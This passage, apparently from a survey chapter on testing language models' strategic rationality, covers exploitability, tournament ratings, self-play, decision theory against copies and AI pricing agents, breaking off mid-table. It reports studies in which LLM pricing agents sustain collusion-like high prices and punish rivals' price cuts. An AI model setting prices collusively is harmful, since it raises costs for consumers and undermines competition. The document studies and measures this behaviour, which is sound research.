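The estimates also assume that the opponent knows exactly which prompt the model saw, including the order of the actions. This assumption greatly affects the estimate for Nemotron, which usually chose the first action listed when it played Column without the tool. When k is 8, an opponent who knows that Column will choose Left can earn 8 times the base prize, compared with 1.875 times in equilibrium. A few very profitable cases like this account for much of Nemotron's 56.2%.

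### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In a small game, the examiner can find the opponent's best response by checking every action. In a large game with hidden information, an exact calculation would have to work through every possible course of play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposes training another AI system to find a good response instead. In small games, this method converged to the exact answer. In larger games, it learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one trained with AlphaZero, a method that learns games by self-play.

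In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used a trained opponent to test Solly, an AI they had built to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three private digits, and players take turns making higher bids about how often a digit appears across all hands. When all the others challenge a bid, the bidder can let it stand or, once, make a higher one. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is not.

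The researchers froze Solly's strategy at various stages of its training and trained new agents, for a million steps each, to win as much as possible against it. In the three-player game, each new agent faced two copies of Solly, and the researchers trained a separate agent for each position at the table. The new agents won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against later versions.

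These figures are lower bounds, because a better-trained opponent might find weaknesses that these agents missed. Dewey and colleagues also tried an agent with a larger neural network, and it did no better, so a large undiscovered weakness is somewhat less likely but still possible.

Ordinary matches can miss weaknesses that a trained opponent finds. In the two-player game, Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 and made a profit, but won only 44% against the trained opponent and lost money. Its 100 hands against expert human players produced no clear winner.

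A language model is harder to test this way because a million steps of play would be slow and expensive. An examiner could train the opponent on a smaller set of recorded choices and then measure how much it wins against new choices, much as Foster did. Outside zero-sum games, it would also help to train a second opponent to minimise the system's payoff, since the opponent that earns the most may not be the one that lowers that payoff the most.

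With three or more players, an agent can also lose because of how the others play together. When Solly faced two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues think the losing copy's bids revealed its hand to the winning one, because both used the same strategy. Training a single opponent against two copies of Solly could not have exposed this problem.

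## Choosing opponents and reading tournament results

Training an opponent to beat a system shows how badly the system can do. Most tests instead measure how well it does against an opponent pool, a set of agents the tester chose. The choice of pool can determine which of two systems looks more rational.

Suppose one seller in the two-seller game always goes premium and another always goes budget. By the earlier arithmetic, the premium seller earns more on average if and only if budget sellers make up more than half the pool. The two agents therefore swap ranks if the share of budget sellers falls from 70% to 30%.

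A direct match between them would not show which choice is better, because the premium seller would win 4 to 3 even if most other sellers went premium and budget was the better choice.

A tester should pick opponents like those the system will meet in use, and pick them before seeing any results. It also helps to report the average payoff against each kind of opponent, because readers can then work out the result for a different mix of them.

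### Programs, equilibrium players, people and other models

Fixed programs are the easiest opponents to score against, but success against one program may not carry over to another. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a language model identified its opponent as a program that always cooperates, then began defecting. That strategy works against a program that never retaliates, but not against one that stops cooperating after the first defection.

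If the tester hides the program's rule, the system also has to work out what it is facing. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker. The models could watch a program play and write opponents to provoke informative moves. Each reconstruction started from a simple default program, and the researchers measured how far it closed the gap between the default program's actions and the hidden program's. GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap and GPT-oss-120b closed 34%. The models then wrote programs to beat the hidden ones, and having the reconstructed code helped the weaker models most.

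In zero-sum games, testers can use an equilibrium player as a standard that stays the same as new systems arrive. But as in the pennies games, it doesn't exploit predictable play. An agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against it on average, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the habit.

Human opponents make sense for testing a system that will deal with people, but recruiting them is slow and expensive. They may also play differently against an AI, as students did in Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing games. Recorded human choices are cheaper, but they can't show how people would react to the system's earlier moves.

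Matches against other language models cost little to run, and the opponents get stronger as models improve. But a system's score depends on which other models enter, so its ranking can fall even if it plays no worse.

### Exploiting opponents without becoming exploitable

A system that does well against weak opponents may be taking risks that stronger opponents would punish. Equilibrium play avoids that risk in two-player zero-sum games but, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes, may win less than it could against weak opponents. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit them usually becomes exploitable too.

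Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. The winner of each round takes 1 from the loser. Here are three possible replies:

| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Each action one third of the time** | 0 | 0 |
| **Paper two thirds, rock one third** | 0.17 | −0.33 |
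| **Always paper** | 0.25 | −1 |

The mix of paper and rock earns two thirds as much profit as always playing paper, and its worst-case loss is a third as large. Playing rock some of the time reduces the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

A method called restricted Nash response finds compromises like this. The player assumes that the opponent will follow the predicted strategy with probability p and will otherwise do whatever hurts the player most. In this example, the mix of paper and rock is best when p is between 2/3 and 8/9. The player should stick to equilibrium when p is lower and always choose paper when p is higher. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that, for some values of p, this approach makes a player much less exploitable with only a slight loss of profit.

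*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) discusses the stricter aim of exploiting opponents while still guaranteeing at least the average payoff that an equilibrium strategy secures. Programs can only approximate an equilibrium in large games such as no-limit poker, so the paper uses the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy as the guaranteed minimum instead.

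A tester can report both an agent's profit and its risk. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores an agent on its average result against a pool of bots and on how much the most successful bot in the pool wins from it. The second score understates the risk, because the most successful bot won, on average, only about 75% as much as an opponent trained to exploit the agent.

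### Ratings and cycles

After a tournament, testers usually give each system a single rating. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a positive strength s, and player i beats player j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j). Elo ratings, used in chess, apply the same idea on a different scale and change after every game. If A beats B twice as often as it loses to B, and B beats C twice as often as it loses to C, then under this model A will beat C four times as often as it loses to C.

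This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The model then predicts even odds for matches whose results are certain.

The ratings can also change without any agent playing differently. Suppose two more agents that always play scissors join the pool, everyone plays everyone else once, and a tie counts as half a win. Rock now scores 3 out of 4, each scissors agent scores 2, and paper scores 1. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that people can manipulate Elo ratings by adding near-copies of an agent. More generally, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds that when results form cycles, ratings depend on who plays whom.

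*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) extends Elo by giving each player extra numbers that capture cycles. It is simpler to publish the result for every pair alongside the ratings. Cycles may be less of a problem among the best players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) cites research that compares many real games to a spinning top because they have many cycles at medium skill levels and few at the highest.

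### The GENSTRAT tournament

Shadarevian and colleagues built a generator of two-player zero-sum card games with betting, so that models would face games they could not have memorised. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, bets, may pay to peek at an opponent's card, and loses three points for each king at the end. From 2,000 usable games, the researchers chose 50 that differed widely. They described each game on five axes:

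- State space is the number of distinct situations a player can face.
- Temporal contingency is how far the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play.
- Opponent dependence is how far that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
- Information is how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- Precision is how much a player loses by narrowly missing the best action, for example by betting slightly too much.

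The researchers measured these axes by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models.

Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Nine of the models started in April 2026, and three joined in September. Each match was a single deal. The models played every deal twice, swapping seats, and knew nothing about their opponent's identity or earlier play. Their instructions were to maximise expected chips.

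The strengths below are average chip margins relative to the average of all twelve models. A margin is the chips a model gains minus the chips its opponent gains, so a model that wins 3 chips from its opponent has a margin of 6.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September) | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** (September) | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
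| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** (September) | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| **Qwen 3.5** | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

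The top four are too close to rank with confidence. The September models have the widest intervals because each played only three to five opponents.

The estimates come from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that uses chip margins instead of wins. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with a ranking by wins, because ranking by wins favours AI models that often win small amounts. For example, a player who wins one chip in each of nine games and loses ten chips in the next has won 90% of its games but lost one chip overall.

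The average results contain a cycle. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.45 chips per game, Sonnet beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.08, and Fable beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44. But this could easily be due to chance. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the model ranked higher on the leaderboard came out ahead, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

The differences between models were largest in games with high temporal contingency. The gap between the top six models and the weakest three was 1.9 chips per game wider in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the third with the least. The ranking was similar in other games, with a correlation of 0.96 with results on ten newly generated betting games and 0.95 with combined results on six games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation.

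GPT-6 Astra did worse than average in one three-card game because of its opponents. The cards are a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9/13 of the time, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. Astra calculated this strategy and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-5.4 folded the queen when it faced a bet, which was right against most of the pool because the bettor nearly always held the king. Astra's bluffs would have made money in a pool of cautious players who fold.

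### Equilibrium opponents and disclosed programs

Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five leading models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

The models could break even without randomising as the equilibrium does. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret in 99.1% of the decisions that the researchers could score. But when they asked it ten times about each situation where the equilibrium randomises, it varied its answer in only 9% of those situations. If Astra played the rest of the game at equilibrium, an opponent who knew these habits could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal. Predictability was therefore much less harmful here than in Foster's matching pennies games. Most of the hardest games were too large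 to solve, so the researchers could compare the models there only by having them play each other.

Three models wrote programs to play 20 of the games, and other models played against those programs. Knowing the program improved a model's result by about 0.7 chips per game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). In five games, the researchers could also score play on a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, though luck could push a score slightly above 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it knew the program and 0.81 when it didn't, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 when it knew the program and 0.71 when it didn't. So these two models could make nearly full use of a known strategy. Llama scored 0.53 whether or not it knew the program.

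This information helped models considerably, but reasoning about the opponent showed no clear benefit, even in games with high opponent dependence. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this by having another language model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. They conclude that reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off" in single deals. Reasoning about one's own cards was associated with higher margins in games where the cards mattered most, as was planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency.

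This finding may reflect the test more than the models. A model that plays one deal against an anonymous opponent has little evidence for predicting that opponent's moves. In the researchers' simulations against simple players, choosing actions to suit the particular opponent also added almost nothing in any of the 50 games. Repeated matches against the same opponent would let models learn more about it and give them more reason to use what they learned.

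### Self-play

Self-play, in which copies of the same AI play each other, can't measure earnings in a zero-sum game because the copies' results always cancel out. In other games, it shows whether copies can reach good outcomes together.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models this way in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told each copy that it was playing against the same model and should maximise its own reward. The copies chose once, at the same time, without communicating. Seven kinds of two-player game counted toward the score, including stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas, and anti-coordination games, in which both players gain by choosing differently. Each player had between two and ten actions to choose from.

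The score compares the pair's joint payoff, a, with three benchmarks. N is the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, O is the best possible joint payoff, and W is the worst. The score is (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise.

In the two-seller game, the 50:50 mix would give an N of 4, while O would be 7 and W would be 0. A pair offering different products would score 1, two budget sellers would score −0.5, and two premium sellers would score −1.

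Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The eleven open-weight models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, did best when the copies had to choose the same action. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in stag hunts and in games where players contribute to a shared benefit. But several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, because both copies tended to pick the same action.

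Copies with identical prompts have the same probability of choosing each action, which limits how well they can do when they need to choose different actions. In the two-seller game, such a pair can average at most about 4.08 between them, by each choosing premium with probability 5/12, and this scores only 0.03. A pair needs some way to tell its members apart to score close to 1.

Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the copies failed because they had no such cue. But the experiment cast one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. The two leading models' high scores suggest that they used these roles, perhaps by following a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". The weaker models may therefore have missed an available cue.

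A rule like this works only if both players use it. Suppose one model always gives Player 1 the premium product and another always gives it to Player 2. If the two models played each other in the two-seller game, they would both offer the same product every time. A tester who used only self-play would miss this problem.

The open-weight models did much worse in games between two teams of two or three copies. With two actions per player, DeepSeek-R1 14B reached 0.59 in games where each team needed enough members to choose the same action. With three actions, no model scored above 0.24 in any kind of team game, and most scores were negative. The researchers left the two leading models out of the team games because of cost.

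These scores measure joint success, not individual rationality. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies that cooperate score 1 and two that defect score 0. Yet defection is the dominant action, and each copy was prompted to maximise its own reward. To decide whether the cooperating copies made a mistake, an examiner has to take a side in a dispute about decision theory.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

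A copy with the same prompt is likely to reason in the same way. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to being the kind that cooperates 90% of the time and the kind that cooperates 10% of the time. If it cooperates, there is a 90% chance that it and its copy are the first kind, so the chance that the copy will cooperate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it defects, the chance is 18%. But if the model is already certain that it always chooses at random with even odds, it learns nothing from its own choice about what the copy will do.

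An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, treating its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose the payoffs are the 3, 0, 5 and 1 used earlier, and the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability s. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3s, and defecting has an expected payoff of s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 82%, the expected payoff is 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting.

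Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. The copies can't affect each other, so defecting is still better whatever the other copy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point with psychological twins. A twin who cooperates gets good evidence that the other will too, but doesn't cause the other to cooperate.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a person can take $1,000 or leave it, and she also gets $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would leave it. Lewis replaced the predictor with a fellow prisoner who faces the same choice. The two theories then disagree even if the prisoners are only slightly alike. With these amounts, and if value is proportional to money, they disagree whenever each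 prisoner thinks the other is more than 50.05% likely to make the same choice.

Lewis thought it rational to take the $1,000 no matter how similar the prisoners are, because each would be $1,000 better off whatever the other did. The main objection is that people who leave the $1,000 usually end up richer. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the situation rewards irrationality. Some add that, before the prediction is made, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the money, even though leaving it later is irrational.

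This last reply matters for AI because developers shape a model's dispositions before its copies meet. A developer who wants two copies to earn as much as possible in this dilemma has good reason to prefer a model that cooperates with its copies. But this doesn't show that cooperating is rational for a copy that has already been deployed. So an examiner can know exactly who the opponent is and still have no agreed correct choice to grade against.

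Language models also differ in whether they cooperate with players similar to themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after seeing a score for their similarity to the other player. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its choices, but never cooperated at higher similarity levels. The models' reasoning mostly cited their own payoffs and rarely the common good, so the models that cooperated seem to have treated cooperation as being in their own interest.

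The researchers define a "similarity equilibrium" to describe this kind of reasoning. Each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the players must choose whatever strategy is best if both use it. With the payoffs above, both players always defect if b is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if b is at least 2/3. Between those values, the probability of cooperation rises gradually with b.

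These thresholds are the same as those for the earlier agent, which values each of the other player's points at w times one of its own. So when a model cooperates with its copy, a tester can't tell from that choice alone whether the model cares about the copy or expects it to make the same choice.

Training can also change which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The researchers scored each attempt against others from the same group and rewarded it relative to the group's average. Groups score higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, but defectors outscore cooperators in a mixed group, so the training reinforced defection. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory.

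A test can assess how well a model reasons about copies without taking a side between decision theories. According to Epoch AI, DTBench, a set of questions created at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, scores models only on its 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, and don't count toward the score. In a game against a copy, an examiner could likewise mark the expected payoffs that a model calculates under each theory, and record its final choice without marking it right or wrong.

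## Testing AI in pricing, bargaining and markets

A company's pricing system faces the same competitors every day, and they can react to what it did the day before. In repeated games like this, very different behaviour can be rational. In real markets, an examiner often can't compute a solution, because nobody knows every competitor's costs and strategy.

### How high prices can last

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price in every round. They earn 10 each if both prices are high and 4 each if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, the low price is dominant.

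Now suppose each firm plans to keep its price high until the other undercuts it, and to charge the low price forever after that. Let δ be the discount factor, the value a firm puts on a dollar of profit next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is worth:

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth:

15 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 15 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Undercutting gains a firm 5 once and then costs it 6 in every later round, so keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when δ is 5/11 (about 0.45) or more. Only a very impatient firm would undercut. The threat of low prices is believable because once both prices are low, neither firm gains by raising its price alone.

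For the same reason, charging low prices in every round is also an equilibrium. With the same threat, the firms could alternate between high and low prices, earning an average of 7 each, if δ is at least 0.67. More generally, by the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, equilibrium play can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure by itself, which is 4 in this game. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that this theory describes which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

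The price level alone therefore doesn't measure rationality:

| How both firms play | Profit per round | Could one firm gain by changing its price? |
|---|---|---|
| **High until undercut, then low** | 10 | No, if δ is at least 5/11 |
| **High whatever happens** | 10 | Yes, 5 in every round |
| **Low whatever happens** | 4 | No |

Firms that would punish undercutting can post the same prices for years as firms that wouldn't. A patient firm is right to keep its price high if its rival would punish a cut, but it gives up profit by doing so if its rival wouldn't.

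### Prices set by language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The two products were similar but not identical, so a firm with a lower price took only some of its rival's customers. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, the demand formula or the number of rounds.

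The researchers first checked that GPT-4 could set prices without a competitor, a task with one right answer. It earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of the rounds after the first 100.

They then ran the two-firm market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more product. Prices exceeded the one-shot equilibrium with both prompts, but the profitability prompt led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given that prompt also answered that undercutting sells more. The two prompts describe the same game, so the wording seems to have influenced which outcome the agents settled on, but this doesn't show that either group reasoned badly.

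Another version of the prompt said that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Average prices barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Fish and colleagues say that a perfectly rational agent should respond to such an instruction. But the prompt didn't say how heavily to discount later profit, and in the example above a firm could value next round's profit at only half of this round's and still keep its price high.

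In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-shot equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist who controlled both firms. Average total profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 in the equilibrium and 33.75 for the monopolist.

Other researchers have found that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up:

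- **The model.** Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the one-shot equilibrium in 76% of runs with the profitability prompt and 29% with the other. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that equilibrium, while a written warning had a weaker effect.
- **The number of sellers.** In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 22% above the one-shot equilibrium with two patient language models, 36% above it with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learner, a simpler program that learns by trial and error.
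- **The format of the task.** Bichler and colleagues studied a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a single price each round from a full record of past prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, based on summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive price.

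An examiner who wants to predict how a pricing system will behave should test it with the prompt, data and output format that the company will use.

### Forcing a price cut

An examiner can't judge whether keeping a price high is rational without knowing how the rival would respond to a cut. Fish and colleagues looked in the price record for signs that agents punished their rivals' price cuts, and found that agents tended to lower their prices after their rivals did. The researchers also reset the market to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which led the agent to set a slightly higher price.

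Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that prices can move together without punishment. In this market, a firm that cares only about its current profit would still respond to a rival's price cut with a cut 29% to 44% as large.

The researchers copy a running market and force one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers cut one firm's price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut. The researchers also compare the first firm's profits in the two markets over the next several rounds to see whether the cut would have been profitable.

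This test can distinguish agents that earn the same profits. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival and then paired each trained version with a copy of itself. In the runs they report in most detail, both pairs earned 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel, a group of sellers that restrict competition to share a monopolist's profit. The version trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its price high but didn't react when its copy cut prices, so either copy could have earned more by cutting its own price. The version trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match cuts in full, so a cut would have lost money. This second result was less reliable, since only four of nine training runs produced agents that punished cuts.

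Of nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching them almost exactly. Its average price was above the monopoly level, but its profit was only 27% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium profit to the monopoly profit, so high prices can hurt sellers too.

Tran and Yu also multiplied every price and cost by ten, as if the market had switched to a smaller currency unit. This shouldn't change where a rational firm sets its price relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. But Qwen3-8B priced well above the monopoly level before the change and close to it afterward. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb tied to the numbers in the prompt.

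### Will reasoning agents reach an equilibrium?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that, under certain conditions, agents in an infinitely repeated game will eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium. The main conditions are:

- Each agent sees all past actions and updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule.
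- Its initial beliefs don't rule out anything that could actually happen.
- It eventually plays a nearly best response to its beliefs, taking future rounds into account.

The proof also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that have no equilibrium without randomising.

The third condition seems to assume much of what an examiner would want to test. Kang shows that an agent can meet it by picking one possible opponent strategy at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and playing a best response to that strategy. The agent doesn't have to calculate an exact best response to all its beliefs. This works if the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and if experience eventually rules out any that would call for a different response. These assumptions are demanding in a real market, where a competitor may use software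 that no one else has seen.

The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the pricing game, they could settle on high prices, low prices or alternation. Kang also proves that agents that only predict the next move and respond to it will end up near an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which here means low prices.

Kang tested three procedures on copies of Qwen 3.5 27B playing each other in five games. The model either chose an action without reasoning, predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, or used the sampling method. Kang ran each game 20 times with each procedure, and each run lasted at least 200 rounds.

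In rounds 190 to 200, the last two procedures always produced actions that fit an equilibrium. Choosing without reasoning did so in four of the five games. This test was easy to pass because actions could fit either an equilibrium of the one-shot game or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a pair passed if both cooperated or both defected.

In a harder test, the prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and included an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it. The sampling method followed this equilibrium at least 99.5% of the time in every game, while the other two procedures never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy rewards, the sampling method scored between 73% and 79%, and the others scored at most 15%.

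These results reflect the sampling procedure more than the model's own planning. The model only had to identify the opponent's strategy from a list. The procedure then simulated possible replies and chose the one that earned the most.

### Comparing play with the best fixed alternative

Without a solution to the game, an examiner can still ask whether the system would have done better by taking the same action every time. Hindsight regret over T rounds is:

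the highest average of u(a, b_t) over every fixed action a − the average payoff actually earned

Here b_t is what the rivals did in round t. Unlike the earlier measure of regret, this one needs only the record of play and the system's own payoffs.

Hindsight regret can mislead because it holds the rivals' actions fixed, although they might have reacted to the alternative. Suppose both firms in the pricing game keep their prices high for ten rounds and earn 100 each in total. Against the same rival prices, a firm that always charged the low price would have earned 150, so its hindsight regret is 5 per round. But if the rival had punished undercutting by switching to the low price from the second round, the firm would have earned only 15 + 9 × 4 = 51.

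*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) recommends measuring policy regret when rivals adapt. Policy regret compares the system's earnings with what an alternative strategy would have earned after rivals reacted to it. To calculate it, the examiner must know the rivals' strategies or be able to rerun the market, as Tran and Yu did. That is possible in a simulation but rarely in a live market.

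Hindsight regret is more reliable when one participant has little influence on the others, as in a large advertising auction, or when the test uses recorded bids that can't change.

Some researchers have proposed detecting uncompetitive pricing with a stricter measure called swap regret. A seller has swap regret if, for some price it used, it would have earned more by charging a different price every time it used that one. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), this measure can identify both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and sellers that have learned collusive strategies. A regulator may want to catch both, but the collusive seller may be acting rationally.

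### Inferring values from bids

Regret can also help an examiner work out what a bidder wants. Economists usually infer bidders' values by assuming their bids form an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, make the weaker assumption that bidders learn from experience well enough to have little hindsight regret. They developed the method for advertising auctions, but it can work with other auction rules. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), the procedure tries every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and picks the one that would give the bidder the least regret.

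Suppose winners pay their own bids, bids are whole numbers, and the highest rival bid is 40 half the time and 60 half the time. An agent always bids 41, so it wins half the auctions. If the item is worth v to the agent, it earns (v − 41)/2 on average, and it would earn v − 61 by bidding 61. Bidding 41 is therefore best if v is between 41 and 81. If the agent's instructions say the item is worth 100, it earns 9.5 less per auction on average than it would by bidding 61.

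Bids used to estimate an agent's value can't also test the assumption behind the estimate, and the same is true of any payoffs inferred from play. But the examiner can compare the inferred value with the one in the instructions, or use it to predict bids in new auctions. If the agent has high regret under every possible value, it either bids badly or expects its rivals to react to its bids.

The method can also greatly underestimate an item's value when bidders hold back to avoid competing. Suppose two agents both value an item at 100 but always bid 60, and a coin toss decides who wins. Either could win every time by bidding 61, so the method would infer that the item is worth only between 60 and 62 to them. It makes this mistake because it ignores how the other agent would respond to a higher bid.

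Fish and colleagues ran repeated auctions between two GPT-4 agents that valued the item equally. When told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, the agents often bid well below the item's value.

### Bidding and bargaining experiments

A marketplace test supports stronger claims about rationality if the other side can't react. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave reasoning models a menu of possible bids and used competing prices from eBay and from AuctionNet, a set of advertising auctions. Because these prices were fixed, the researchers could calculate the best bid exactly. The models' wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. Most of their losses came after they had written down the value of the best option, and they often passed over the bid that was best by their own calculations. This is good evidence of irrational choice, but it doesn't show how the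 models would handle competitors who respond.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* tests models as competing sellers in auctions where price is one of several factors and preferences change partway through. Some agents bid at cost, gave up, or adjusted too little after the change. Adjusting too little suggests poor learning, but bidding at cost is harder to judge. A seller that bids at cost makes no profit even when it wins, so the bid was a mistake if a higher one had any chance of winning. If its rivals also bid at cost, it may have had no way to earn more.

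A low sale price doesn't by itself show that an AI bargained irrationally. Suppose an item costs the AI 40 to supply and a buyer values it at 100. Both gain from any price in between, including 45. If the AI cares only about its profit from this deal, an examiner can mark it wrong for agreeing to a price below 40 or for rejecting a final offer of 45. To judge the rest of the negotiation, the examiner needs to know how the buyer would have responded to other offers. For example, if the buyer is a program that accepts any price up to 80, an AI that settles for 45 has given up 35 in profit.

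### Individual choices and group outcomes

Agents that each choose well can still do badly as a group, as two firms with low prices do in the pricing game. Two firms that always keep their prices high do well as a group, earning 10 each, although each chooses badly because it could gain by undercutting the other.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when people with different goals send their own agents to share a resource. It compares these teams with a single coordinating agent that serves everyone, across five models and 77 scenarios, including a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar and group food orders.

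In the computing scenarios, each agent had a list of jobs to run for one researcher, and there wasn't enough budget for all of them. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible total:

| Model | Coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

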